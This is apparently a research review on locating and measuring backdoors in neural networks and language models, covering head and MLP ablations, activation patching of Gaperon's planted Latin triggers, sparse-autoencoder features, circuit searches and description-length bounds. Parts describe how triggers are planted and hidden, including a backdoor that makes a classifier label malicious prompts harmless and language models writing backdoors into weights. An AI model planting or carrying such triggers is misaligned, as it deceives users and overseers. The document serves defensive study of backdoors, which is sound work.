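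Lin, Yu and colleagues studied these heads to explain a defence that trains the model on two additional triggers. After this training, the most important layer in Qwen2.5 moved from layer 18 to layer 4, and disabling one head in layer 4 lowered the ASR by an average of 94%. The original trigger also tended to produce the new triggers' response, so the figures before and after training do not measure quite the same behaviour. Even so, a head count from before further training may not apply afterwards.

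### What a count of heads leaves out

Yu and colleagues planted their backdoors by changing the weights of both attention heads and MLPs but searched only the heads, so their count could miss much of the backdoor. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) found that MLPs mattered more in a smaller Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, that flags malicious prompts but labels them as harmless when the trigger is present.

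Lelle patched activations in four neighbouring layers at a time. In the middle-to-late layers, patching the output of the matrix that writes each MLP's result to the residual stream lowered the trigger's success rate from 73.3% to 3.3%. Patching another MLP matrix, which controls how strongly the neurons respond, lowered it to 10.0%. Patching the matrix that determines what information attention heads pass on made little difference. A search limited to heads would probably have found no small removal set here.

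The layers are later than in GPT-2 Medium, where the important MLPs were in layers 2 to 6 of 24. Lelle's result comes from one clean and one backdoored version of the model, so the difference might reflect the model, the task or chance. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* and other work on Gaperon also find trigger heads, so MLPs do not always account for most of a backdoor's effect.

Hughes and colleagues deleted attention heads and MLP layers across their benchmark of backdoored models and compared the attack success rate (ASR) with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For backdoors that stop a model refusing harmful requests, deleting half the heads reduced the ASR from about 21% to 10%, and deleting half the MLP layers reduced it to about 7%. The models kept about three quarters of their MMLU score. Hughes and colleagues take this as a sign that the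 backdoor uses a sparser circuit than general knowledge does.

The difference is smaller than it seems, because guessing on a four-choice test gives a score of 0.25. A fall from 0.58 to 0.44 is a 42% loss of the score above chance, while deleting half the heads removed 52% of the ASR. The evidence is somewhat stronger for MLP layers, where the loss was 67%.

For backdoors that make the model's answers negative in tone, deleting half of either kind of module lowered the ASR from 46% to about 26%, with a similar loss of knowledge. When Hughes and colleagues deleted 90%, the ASR rose to between 61% and 81%, although the MMLU score fell to chance. The judge, another language model that looked for strong negative sentiment, may have misread broken text. That is more likely than the backdoor becoming more effective in a model this damaged. Running the same test on prompts without the trigger would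 show whether the rise depended on the trigger.

The best ranking of heads also varies with the trigger. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) compared six ways of choosing heads to delete without knowing the trigger. A gradient-based ranking worked best against a grammatical trigger, while two other methods worked better against triggers based on writing style. A large head count may therefore mean only that the ranking did not suit the trigger.

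### How to run and score the count

Someone who has planted the trigger, and so knows it exactly, can avoid most of these problems:

1. Include MLPs as well as heads, and test them at the trigger's own position as well as at the end of the prompt.
2. Build the comparison prompts by replacing the trigger with neutral words. When Kulumba and colleagues corrupted the prompt's representation with random noise, the model's output broke down in most cases, which made the early layers seem more important than they were. Neutral words removed the trigger and kept the output coherent.
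3. Take averages for ablation from prompts without the trigger, and repeat the final test with zeros.
4. Choose the parts on one set of prompts and test them on another. In the replication, ablating 32 heads in Qwen2.5 left an ASR of 80.9% on prompts from the training data and 74.2% on new ones.
5. Restore any deleted parts that the removal set does not need, as with pruned channels, and compare the result with random sets of the same size from the same layers.
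6. Measure the share of good answers with and without the trigger, both before and after the ablation.

The last step needs all four numbers. Suppose 66% of a model's answers are good without the trigger and none are good with it. After one ablation, 30% are good with the trigger and 64% without it. After a second, separate ablation, 30% are good in both cases. The behavioural attack success rate is 55% for both ablations, because it compares answers to triggered prompts only with the model's original performance. But after the first ablation, the backdoor still works on many prompts. After the second, the trigger no longer lowers the share of good answers, but the ablation has damaged the model. Neither set of parts is acceptable for removal. The first needs more deletions, and the second probably includes parts that the ordinary task depends on.

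## Following the trigger signal from input to output

Deleting heads and layers shows which parts a backdoor depends on, but not what each part does. Activation patching can trace the trigger's signal through the network, and researchers have done this most fully for the Gaperon models. Yu and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning finished models, whereas Gaperon's developers mixed theirs into the original training data. According to *Gaperon*, the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on about four trillion tokens, including 25,600 examples of the French trigger, each used once. The data included the same number of examples of a second Latin phrase, which switches the output to German and works on 98.3% of test documents. French made up 24% to 39% of the training tokens, and German less than 1%.

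Three studies have traced these triggers. All come from Inria, the French research institute that built the models, so no other group has replicated the results yet.

### Heads that handle French with and without the trigger

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, the researchers compared the attention heads that respond to a trigger with the heads that handle the output language in ordinary text. They took 1,000 English passages, cut each one off after 20 to 100 words, and added either the real trigger or one of ten fake Latin phrases with the same number of tokens in each word. They averaged each head's output over the runs with the real trigger, then pasted that average into runs with a fake one, one head at a time. A head's score is

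Δ = log p(y, with the head replaced) − log p(y, with nothing replaced)

where y is the first token of a French continuation. To find the ordinary language heads, they left out the triggers and pasted averages from runs on French passages into runs on English ones, again scoring the first token of a French continuation.

They kept the ten highest-scoring heads from each experiment and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the French lists share five heads, for an index of 5/15, or 0.33. The German lists share six, for an index of 6/14, or 0.43. Across three model sizes and both languages, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43. Two random lists of ten from the 8-billion-parameter model's 1,024 heads would share 0.1 heads on average, for an expected index below 0.01.

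The model uses many of the same language heads for Italian and Spanish, for which the developers planted no triggers, so these heads are not a by-product of the triggers. The triggers seem to use heads that the model already needed for ordinary text.

However, random lists are a weak comparison. Both experiments score a head by how much it raises the probability of a French word, so a head that promotes French words will rank high in both, whatever activated it. The overlap is good evidence that the trigger and ordinary French share their last processing steps, but it is little help in explaining how the model recognises the trigger. The heads' positions fit this reading, since most of the 8-billion-parameter model's trigger heads are in the upper third of the network and the clearest shared ones for French are in layers 27 and 30 (numbered from 0 to 31).

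A shared head can produce different outputs for the trigger and for ordinary French. The researchers compared the most strongly shared head's average outputs in the two cases using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.37 for French in the 8-billion-parameter model and ranged from 0.13 to 0.80 across models and languages. The similarity between the head's French and German outputs was closer to zero. The head clearly distinguishes the languages, but its output with the trigger only partly resembles its normal French output.

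The researchers also ablated the shared heads and measured perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts a text less well. For German, this raised perplexity by roughly 0.2 to 50 more than ablating the same number of random heads did. For French, perplexity barely changed in the two larger models, so the shared heads are unlikely to be a removal set for the French trigger in those models.

The researchers suggest that the large amount of French training data gave the models backup routes. This would resemble the OR gate described earlier, in which each part can pass on the signal but none is necessary. Perplexity may also be too coarse a measure, because it covers the whole French continuation, and after a few French words the model can predict more of them without a trigger.

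### From nine tokens to one position

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model in more detail. The trigger is nine tokens long and ends the prompt, so the model predicts the next word from the position of the ninth token. To find the layer at which the signal reaches that position, they corrupted the trigger and restored the residual stream there, one layer at a time.

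Restoring only the last position at layer 0 had almost no effect, because the last token alone is not the trigger. Recovery rose most steeply around layers 4 and 5, and Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the model assembles the signal at the last position in layers 3 to 7. Restoring all nine positions recovered almost the full effect even at layer 0.

Only attention heads can move information between positions, so Kulumba and colleagues patched each of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 separately. The head with the largest effect recovered 2% to 3%, and the ten largest effects together came to 20% to 25%. When the trigger's tokens were scrambled, all 128 effects were close to zero, so the effects depend on the order of the Latin tokens, not just their presence.

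The cut-off of ten heads is convenient but does not give the size of a complete circuit. Most of the recovery is unexplained, and the head-by-head search covered only four layers. It left out layers 0 and 17, where blocking attention to the trigger's tokens had the largest effect in Kulumba and colleagues' experiment. The 20% to 25% also looks like a sum of the heads' separate effects. If the heads work mainly in combination, restoring all ten at once could recover much more. Without that test, and without deleting all ten together, the heads cannot be called a sufficient set or a removal set.

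Kulumba and colleagues then reversed the experiment. They left the trigger intact and replaced only the last position's state with one from a corrupted prompt. This removed about 95% of the preference for French when the corrupted prompt had neutral words in place of the trigger, and over 100% when it had random noise. They tested every layer with noise and three layers with neutral words. They conclude that the whole circuit passes through this one position.

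A transformer predicts the next word from the last position, so every behaviour has to pass through that position by the end. The experiments differ slightly on how early the trigger's signal depends on that position alone. The restoration test suggests around layer 7. But blocking attention to the trigger's tokens in the late layers had no effect, while extending the block back towards layer 17 gradually weakened the signal. The model therefore still seems to use attention to those tokens well after layer 7. When Kulumba and colleagues corrupted the nine positions separately, only the last one mattered, but that test began at layer 28.

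### The signal in the middle layers

Between recognition and output, the trigger signal is present in a form that a classifier for French does not detect. Kulumba and colleagues trained a linear classifier at each layer to tell French text from English, using 30 pairs of sentences. The classifiers recognised ordinary French at every layer, but they labelled triggered prompts as English between layers 17 and 26 and as French at the last layer. Corrupting the last position in those middle layers still disabled the trigger, so the signal was present there.

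Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal to the natural French direction, meaning it has no component along that direction. This is hard to establish from their measurements. The difference between French and English sentences points in a consistent direction only in layers 0 to 5, so the middle layers have no stable French direction to compare the signal with. Thirty pairs are also very few in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where many different classifiers could separate them perfectly. The result still shows that a defender who searches the middle layers for signs of French could miss the trigger.

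*LLM Forensics* looks for the signal with sparse autoencoders, whose features each correspond to a direction in the model's internal state. At layer 15, some features of the attention and MLP outputs detected the triggers almost perfectly, but deleting them hardly changed the model's behaviour. Features of the residual stream had much larger effects:

| Trigger | Switches language, autoencoder in place | After deleting the best single feature | After deleting ten features | Untriggered prompts, one feature added |
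|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 82% | 15% | 3% | 89% |
| German | 92% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Removing one direction therefore suppresses most of the switching, and adding one is enough to produce French without the trigger. The same feature was the best detector of both triggers. It may indicate that a trigger is present, while other directions determine which language follows. None of the features tested in this autoencoder could make the model switch to German. The researchers suggest that the model's limited German training makes a switch easier to disrupt than to create. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a feature from another layer-15 autoencoder, trained on text without triggers, switched 93% of untriggered prompts to German.

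The table shows the best results of a search that benefited from knowing the trigger. Triggered examples made up 1% of the autoencoder's training text. When they made up about 0.02%, deleting the best feature lowered the French rate by only 23 percentage points and the German rate by 2. The autoencoder was also trained to use only one feature per token, so deleting the active feature may erase most of what the autoencoder preserved about that token. But after the researchers deleted the ten French candidates, the model continued in English on 89% of the triggered prompts, so the deletion did not simply turn its output into nonsense.

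In the last layer, the signal becomes ordinary French output. Restoring the last MLP's output recovered about 62% of the trigger's effect, with similar results for noise and neutral words. The attention heads in layer 17 had the next largest effect, at 22%, though it varied widely between prompts. Kulumba and colleagues add the two to get 84% and attribute the remaining 16% to smaller contributions and interactions. But these percentages overlap, and adding just the ten early heads would bring the total above 100%.

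*LLM Forensics* finds the same change after the last MLP. The best French feature there mostly promotes common French words. Deleting the candidate features at this point did not suppress the switch, and the French rate rose slightly, from 71% to 77%. These features result from the switch to French, so they don't count as part of the trigger detector.

### Two different lists of ten heads

Both head studies list about ten heads for the French trigger, but the lists differ. Kulumba and colleagues' heads are in layers 3 to 6 and combine the trigger's tokens. Most of the heads in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* are in much later layers and influence the choice of language. If both lists are right, recognition and output together involve about 20 heads.

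The studies agree that recognition happens early. With fake triggers for comparison, the signal in the 8-billion-parameter model settles at the last trigger token within the first 7.5% to 12.5% of the network, or by about layer 4. Across all three model sizes, the usual range is 7.5% to 25%. Kulumba and colleagues found a slightly later range, layers 3 to 7, possibly because of how they corrupted the trigger. At layer 3, restoring the last position recovered 1% of the effect when random noise had replaced the trigger, but 47% when neutral words had. The noise disrupted the later heads that still had to attend to the other trigger tokens, so the signal appeared to form later than it did.

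This also makes the 20% to 25% figure for the early heads less certain. Kulumba and colleagues repeated their tests of the last position and the last MLP with neutral words, but not their test of individual heads. Fake Latin phrases would be an even better comparison than neutral words, because they keep the trigger's token count and general appearance without the sequence the model learned.

The studies partly disagree about the later layers. One of the late trigger heads is in layer 17, where Kulumba and colleagues also found a large attention effect. But they conclude that no individual part adds to the signal between layers 8 and 30, which fits poorly with that effect and with the trigger heads in layers 27 and 30. In their later tests, they patched all of a layer's heads together, so other heads in the same layer could have offset one that promoted French. Pasting in averages instead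 of outputs from the same prompt may also have changed the ranking.

Kulumba and colleagues studied one trigger in one model. Their results for German were too noisy to interpret, which they attribute to the shortage of German training data, although the trigger works almost every time. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* covers three model sizes and two triggers, but only one model family and one kind of backdoor. It does not establish whether harmful backdoors also take over existing circuits. A backdoor that changes the language can more easily share circuits because the model already writes French, while one that required a new skill might need more parts of its own.

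### The same circuit in four units

The French trigger's circuit can be counted as one position, one direction, ten heads or one MLP. Inria's documentation page for the model, *Gaperon-1125-8B*, lists the dimensions needed to convert these into numbers. The residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide, each head works with 128 numbers, and each MLP has 14,336 neurons.

A head has a query matrix, which determines what it looks for, and an output matrix, which writes its result to the residual stream. Each contains 4,096 × 128 weights, so ten heads have

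10 × 2 × 4,096 × 128 = 10,485,760 weights

An MLP in this architecture has three matrices, two that read from the stream and one that writes to it, which gives

3 × 4,096 × 14,336 = 176,160,768 weights

| Unit | Count | Share of such units | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token position | 1 | 1 of the trigger's 9 | 4,096 activations per layer |
| Direction in the residual stream | 1 | 1 of 4,096 dimensions | 4,096 coordinates |
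| Attention head | 10 | 1% of 1,024 | 10.5 million query and output weights |
| MLP | 1 | 3% of 32 | 176 million weights |

A researcher could accurately report that the trigger depends on a single direction or that it involves an MLP with 176 million weights, about 43,000 times as many numbers as the direction contains. The choice of unit affects the circuit's apparent size far more than any measurement error in the experiments.

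The rows also describe different kinds of things. A position has no weights of its own, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. The signal's passing through one of the nine positions shows where it is in the text, but does not mean that it uses only a ninth of the network. A direction likewise describes the signal but not the components that create and read it. Its 4,096 coordinates would be enough to specify a vector for steering the model towards French, but not to recognise the three Latin words.

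Even the ten-head figure depends on which matrices it includes. Each head also uses a key matrix, which determines what queries can match, and a value matrix, which carries the information to be moved. In this model, groups of four heads share one set of key and value matrices. The ten early heads are spread over four layers, so they use between four and ten sets, each with about a million weights. Including these sets brings the total to between 15 and 21 million weights. Adding the ten late heads would roughly double that.

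The MLP figure is probably much too large an estimate of what the trigger needs. Kulumba and colleagues restored the MLP's whole output, so their result does not show how many of its 14,336 neurons matter. Each neuron has 12,288 weights, so if 100 neurons were enough, the count would fall from 176 million weights to 1.2 million. They also did not separately delete this MLP, so the 62% figure does not establish that the MLP is a removal set.

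The model also uses most of the counted weights on ordinary text. The last MLP helps predict every token the model writes, in any language. Half of the ten late trigger heads for French are also among the top ten for ordinary French. The other five have 5.2 million query and output weights, but they may not be exclusive to the trigger either, since a head ranked eleventh for ordinary French would still count as separate. The early heads did not respond to the scrambled trigger, but they may still contribute on ordinary text. Researchers would have to delete them and measure performance on text without triggers to find out.

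Description length depends on what the trigger adds to the model's existing machinery. The most direct way to measure this would be to compare Gaperon with an otherwise identical model trained without the triggers, but Inria planted them in every Gaperon model. The published experiments can therefore show which existing parts the trigger uses, but not the size of the smallest edit that would add the trigger to a clean version of the model.

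## Isolating a subnetwork that still runs the trigger

Activation patching on Gaperon picked out ten early heads that help assemble the French trigger, but it did not show whether those ten are enough. A researcher could test this by disabling everything else that could carry the signal and checking whether the model still switches to French. If it does, the remaining parts are a sufficient set. Researchers have mostly used automated searches for such sets to study ordinary behaviour, such as closing a bracket. In one search for an image backdoor, about one weight in 2,000 kept the trigger working 94% of the time, though that figure needs a lot of qualification.

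### How the searches work

The simplest search starts with the whole network and disables one part at a time, leaving the part disabled if the behaviour barely changes and restoring it if the behaviour breaks. ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, works this way on the connections inside a language model. Deleting a single part from the full network doesn't reveal the three hand-built detectors of weight 10, but this search disables two of them and keeps the last.

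A learned mask deals with all the parts at once. Every part gets a gate that is either open (1) or closed (0), and the search minimises

error of the gated network + λ × number of open gates

where λ is the price of keeping one more part. Training relies on slopes, and a gate that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful slope. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, get round this by attaching an adjustable number to each gate. The gate is open when the number is positive, but the program updates the number as if the gate opened gradually, along a smooth S-shaped curve. A closed gate replaces the part's output with its average over the training text. In their tests, learned masks gave much smaller circuits than simply keeping the parts with the largest estimated effect on the task.

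A mask can also cover edges, the connections from one part's output to another part's input. A head in the last layer of the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model can read from 1,024 earlier sources: 992 heads, 31 MLPs and the token's initial representation. A search over heads keeps or drops all of those connections together, even if the trigger needs only two or three. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) treat the choice of edges as a single optimisation problem. They argue that earlier methods relied on slow searches or inaccurate approximations.

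To find a backdoor, the error has to cover inputs both with and without the trigger.

### One weight in 2,000

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quarantine*, trained image classifiers on data in which 1% of the images carried a 5-by-5-pixel patch and the attacker's label. They then deleted the smallest 20% of the weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and retrained the network on the same poisoned data. They repeated this many times. After 34 rounds, about 0.05% of the weights (0.8³⁴) remain.

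Removing up to about 90% of the weights left both the attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy close to their original levels. With only 0.05% of its weights left, a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 still had an ASR of 94.49%, but its clean accuracy had fallen to 11.38%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. Chen, Zhang and colleagues call such a subnetwork a "winning Trojan ticket", after the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a sparse subnetwork able to match it when trained alone.

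The standard 20-layer ResNet for these pictures has about 270,000 weights, so 0.05% would be around 135. The true count may be higher, because pruning of this kind usually doesn't remove the rescaling parameters of batch normalisation, and this network has nearly 1,400 of them.

The two scores do not establish that the subnetwork still detects the trigger. A network that assigned every picture to the target class would have an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 10%, which is not far from the published result. To tell whether the subnetwork detects the trigger, we would need to know how often it chooses the target class when there is no trigger.

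Some indirect evidence suggests that the subnetwork does detect something. Chen, Zhang and colleagues searched for the smallest patch that would make a network classify images of random noise as each class. For the target class, the sparse subnetwork required a patch with a total size of 29.8 pixels, close to the real trigger's 25. If the subnetwork put every image in the target class regardless of its content, the patch could have shrunk to almost nothing. In a sparse network trained without poisoned data, every class required a patch of at least 240 pixels.

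Patches recovered from sparse subnetworks also worked better than patches recovered from the full networks:

| Network | Images | ASR of patch from full network | ASR of patch from sparse subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 48.0% | 99.6% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 13.0% | 81.8% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 33.6% | 100.0% |
| DenseNet-100 | CIFAR-10 | 13.7% | 66.9% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-100 | 13.8% | 98.7% |
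| ResNet-18 | Nine-class version of ImageNet | 9.8% | 98.7% |

These rates are for the recovered patches, not the planted trigger. For both ResNet-18 networks, searching the full network also gave the wrong target class, while searching the subnetwork gave the right one. Extreme pruning therefore probably removes much of the ordinary task and leaves a response to the trigger.

Even so, training adjusted the surviving weights after every round of pruning, so they are not a piece of the original network. The training data contained the trigger, and each round could rebuild the detector with whatever weights were left. The result is evidence that a very sparse network can learn to respond to a coloured patch, but it does not measure how much of the full network the trigger used. Chen, Zhang and colleagues obtained similar subnetworks with SNIP, which normally chooses the weights to keep before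 training starts, when there is no trigger detector to find.

They also found that the ASR fell after ten more training steps on the poisoned data, and concluded that the pattern of surviving connections encodes most of the trigger's effect. The result seems to count against that conclusion, because the extra steps changed the weights' values but not the pattern, so the values must matter too.

### Circuits in weight-sparse language models

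Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed how the network is trained rather than how the subnetwork is found. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

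Each of the 20 test tasks had two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. The circuit for each task was the smallest one found with an average error of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. Its size was its number of edges, meaning the non-zero weights that connect its parts. Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted Python code equally well.

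The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. (A node here is a neuron, one channel of an attention head, or a point where a part reads from or writes to the residual stream.) It works in two steps:

1. At the opening mark, one neuron in the first MLP responds to either kind of quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark. It then copies the second neuron's signal, which determines the closing mark.

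This conditional rule is not a backdoor, because both kinds of quotation mark are common in the training data and the model needs the rule for its ordinary work. The other 19 tasks are also ordinary Python. Gao and colleagues suggest applying the method to a narrow set of texts about something like deception or refusal, which would be closer to a trigger.

That proposal relies on "bridges", functions that translate between the internal states of a dense model and a sparse one trained to imitate it. In a first test, changing the quotation-mark signal in a four-layer sparse model and translating the change into its dense counterpart made the dense model much more likely to choose the other mark. This shows that the two models share some structure, but a circuit size measured in the sparse model still applies only to that model.

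The 16-fold difference in circuit size came from how the models were trained, since the tasks were the same and the models predicted code about equally well. The size of a circuit therefore depends on more than the complexity of its rule. A trigger could likewise need far more weights in a dense network than in a sparse one, even if both had learned the same rule.

Small circuits in these models are still connected to the rest of the network. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 edges, and the circuit uses nine of them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. But it notes that a single weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

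Some of the smallest counts also depend on manual adjustments. Gao and colleagues describe a circuit of seven nodes and four edges that tracks how deeply lists are nested. To make it that small, they left out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons that they judged redundant, and rescaled two of the remaining signals to compensate. They warn that rescaling can hide a real contribution, though they think it is harmless here.

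### Why a search gives only an upper limit

Proving that no smaller circuit works is much harder than finding a circuit that works. The 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model has about 3 × 10²³ sets of ten heads, far too many to test.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that deciding whether a multi-layer perceptron contains a sufficient circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete, even for a single input. No efficient method can therefore answer the question in every case unless P equals NP. Requiring the circuit to work on all possible inputs puts the question in a class that most theorists believe is harder still. The problem remains hard for shallow networks.

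Adolfi and colleagues also rule out any efficient method that guarantees a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of it. Finding the smallest removal set is hard in the same ways. These are worst-case results, so a particular trained network could be easier, but Adolfi and colleagues consider that unlikely given how circuit searches have performed so far.

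An efficient search can find a quasi-minimal circuit, which has at least one part it cannot lose without breaking the behaviour. The search lists the neurons in any order and tests the effect of deleting them from the start of the list up to different points. The behaviour works with no deletions and fails when every neuron is gone, so at some point one more deletion breaks it. Binary search finds such a point among half a million neurons in about 19 tests. The neurons left just before the break are sufficient for the behaviour, but many of them may be unnecessary. The point where an ASR curve collapses during pruning gives the same kind of circuit.

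Deleting parts one at a time takes many more tests and usually leaves a smaller subnetwork, but it can still stop before reaching the smallest one. In the exclusive-or network of Hadad and colleagues, the output is always x₂, and the first of the six parts computes x₂ by itself. A one-at-a-time search can delete only the sixth part, which is always zero, because removing any one of the other five changes the output. Whatever order the search follows, it ends with five parts, although the first alone would be enough.

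Hadad and colleagues also get a lower limit on the size of a sufficient set from their rule that every sufficient set overlaps every removal set. Their program collects all removal sets with up to three members and computes the smallest set that overlaps every one of them. No sufficient set can be smaller. With three detectors of weight 1.2, each detector is a removal set by itself, so the lower limit is three, and a search that returned all three would have found the minimum. In small image classifiers, some circuits from one-at-a-time searches matched the lower limit. Like the overlap rule, the method may fail if the circuit also has to stay inactive on clean inputs.

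A backdoor can have more than one smallest circuit. With three detectors of weight 10, any one of them is sufficient, and a search returns whichever it leaves until last. In the exclusive-or network, the first part alone gives the right output, and so does any of the four pairs that combine the second or third part with the fourth or fifth. The number of smallest circuits grows quickly with redundancy. A trigger that needs any 10 of 20 identical neurons has 184,756. Two correct searches can therefore return completely different neurons for the same backdoor.

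A single circuit can also fit several descriptions. When each feature is either 0 or 1, the detector ReLU(a + b − 1) gives the same output as a × b and as the smaller of a and b. The three formulas differ only for values in between. If both features are 0.5, they give 0, 0.25 and 0.5.

A network may contain a backdoor even if a search finds none. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, ordinary image classifiers can contain backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect.

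### Controls for a sufficiency claim

A mask search can create the behaviour it is supposed to find. Suppose a clean network has two neurons that both compute ReLU(a + b − 1). One adds 10 to the target class's score and the other subtracts 10, so they cancel out and the network has no backdoor. A search for the smallest subnetwork that responds to a and b will delete the second neuron and leave what looks like a one-neuron backdoor.

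The best check is to run the same search, with the same trigger and target class, on a network trained without the backdoor. If the search finds an equally small subnetwork there, the count reflects the search rather than the backdoor. In ten runs on unpoisoned data, Chen, Zhang and colleagues' procedure wrongly detected a peak in attack success rate twice. The weights should also stay fixed during the search, because retraining on triggered inputs can create a new trigger detector.

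Adjusting the output after pruning can have a similar effect. Gao and colleagues rescale and shift the pruned model's output scores before measuring its error, and say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. For a trigger, the adjustment could change the count. The target class needs more than 3 points to win, and a detector of weight 2 adds 2 points, so the original network needs two detectors. If the adjustment adds 1.5 points to that class on every input, one detector is enough, and the network still behaves normally without the trigger.

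Random masks show whether the choice of parts matters, but only if they leave the network connected. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that random pruning did not preserve the trigger, but a random mask that keeps only 0.05% of the weights can easily fail by disconnecting the network. The first layer of the standard 20-layer ResNet has 432 weights, and a random choice of 135 from the whole network would include none of them about 80% of the time, in which case the image cannot affect the output. A fairer random mask keeps the same number of weights in each layer as the mask it is compared with.

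The subnetwork also has to work on inputs that were not used in the search. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits for different variants of one task can share few edges, and that a circuit found on one variant can fail on another. For the French trigger, a search that used only the original word order might drop heads that the model needs for other orders. The test should include those orders, new English texts before the trigger, and prompts that contain only one or two of the Latin words. The subnetwork should not produce French on prompts with no trigger.

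Passing such tests may not require a much larger circuit. For handwritten digits, Hadad and colleagues found circuits averaging 12.6 neurons when they checked only a sample of inputs, but just 19% of these stayed close to the full network's output under every small change to the image. When they required proof that a circuit would stay close, the average rose only to 15.8 neurons, though each circuit took about ten minutes to find instead of a third of a second.

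Gao and colleagues also run the opposite test, deleting the circuit from the otherwise intact model and checking that performance on the task collapses, as it did for their Python circuits. A trigger circuit with a backup elsewhere could fail this test, but its size would still be an upper limit on the smallest sufficient set.

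## Converting a count into bits

Circuit searches count neurons, heads or weights, but the complexity of a rule such as "answer 'airplane' when the patch is present" has no natural unit of that kind. Comparing the two requires a common unit, and information theory provides one, the number of bits needed to describe something.

### Description length and the two-part code

The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to specify it in a fixed code. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares three sequences of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001 2,500 times, so a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and its shortest program almost certainly must contain the sequence itself. The third has about four times as many zeros as ones but no other pattern, so it compresses to roughly 7,200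 bits.

If the code is a general-purpose programming language, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object is called the object's Kolmogorov complexity. No algorithm can find the shortest program in every case, so a figure obtained in practice is usually an upper limit. Switching to another language changes the length by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. That constant hardly matters for a description of a million bits, but it can be larger than a description of 200 bits.

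A two-part code first states a hypothesis H and then uses it to describe the data D, for a total of

L(H) + L(D | H)

Grünwald gives the example of fitting a curve to points. A curve with more terms takes more bits to state but leaves smaller errors to list. If the hypothesis H assigns probabilities to the data D, describing the data given H takes −log₂ P(D | H) bits, so an outcome with a probability of one quarter takes two bits.

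The same code can describe what a backdoored network does. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) had language models plant backdoors by editing other networks' weights directly. One edit made a ResNet-18 classify CIFAR-10 photographs as airplanes if they had a white 4-by-4 patch in the lower right corner. Suppose a sender and receiver both have the original network and the test images, and the sender has to convey the edited network's answers. The hypothesis is that the edited network answers "airplane" if the patch is present and otherwise gives the original network's answer.

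That hypothesis is right for all 2,250 triggered test images, so they need no corrections. On the 10,000 clean images, accuracy fell from 91.96% to 90.53%, so at least 143 answers changed. Identifying 143 images out of 10,000 takes about 1,080 bits, and giving each a new class takes another 450. Describing every pixel of the patch, its position and the target class takes about 400 bits. In this simple code, the edit's side effects therefore take more bits to describe than the rule.

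### The bits a backdoor adds to its host

We can measure the complexity a backdoor adds as the length of the shortest description of the backdoored behaviour, given the clean network. The clean network's millions of weights don't add to the description's length, because it has to cover only the difference.

*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) defines the description length of a function as the length of the shortest hypothesis that produces it. A particular set of weights therefore gives only an upper limit on that length. The hand-built networks with one and three detectors follow the same rule, so they have the same description length, which is at most the smaller of their two bit counts.

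A count of components gives an upper limit in a similar way. Suppose that the host has N components with p weights each, and that overwriting k of them produces the backdoored network. A message can specify the change in two steps:

1. It identifies the k components. There are C(N, k) ways to choose k components from N, so this takes log₂ C(N, k) bits.
2. It lists their new weights. At b bits per weight, this takes k × p × b bits.

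The receiver also needs a program that reads the message, overwrites the weights and runs the network. The program's length is a constant, c, which can also include the dozen or so bits that state k. This gives

L(backdoored behaviour | host) ≤ log₂ C(N, k) + kpb + c

*Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* uses the same expression for the number of bits needed to pick d elements out of m, plus a constant for the program that rebuilds the object. The inequality guarantees a short description when k is small, but the description can also be short when k is large.

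The value of b is partly a choice. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that a two-part code for a neural network has to round the parameters to some precision, and that the precision affects the trade-off between the two parts. The bound is valid at any precision that leaves the backdoored behaviour intact. If rounding changes some answers, those answers also have to be included in the message.

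The formula requires a set of changes that turns the host into the backdoored network, and a removal set does not automatically provide one. Deleting a removal set from the backdoored network leaves a pruned network, and putting the deleted parts back restores the backdoor, so the bound holds with the pruned network as the host. But the pruned network may still contain most of the backdoor. With three detectors of weight 1.2, for example, the bound covers only the bits needed to restore one detector to a host that already has the other two.

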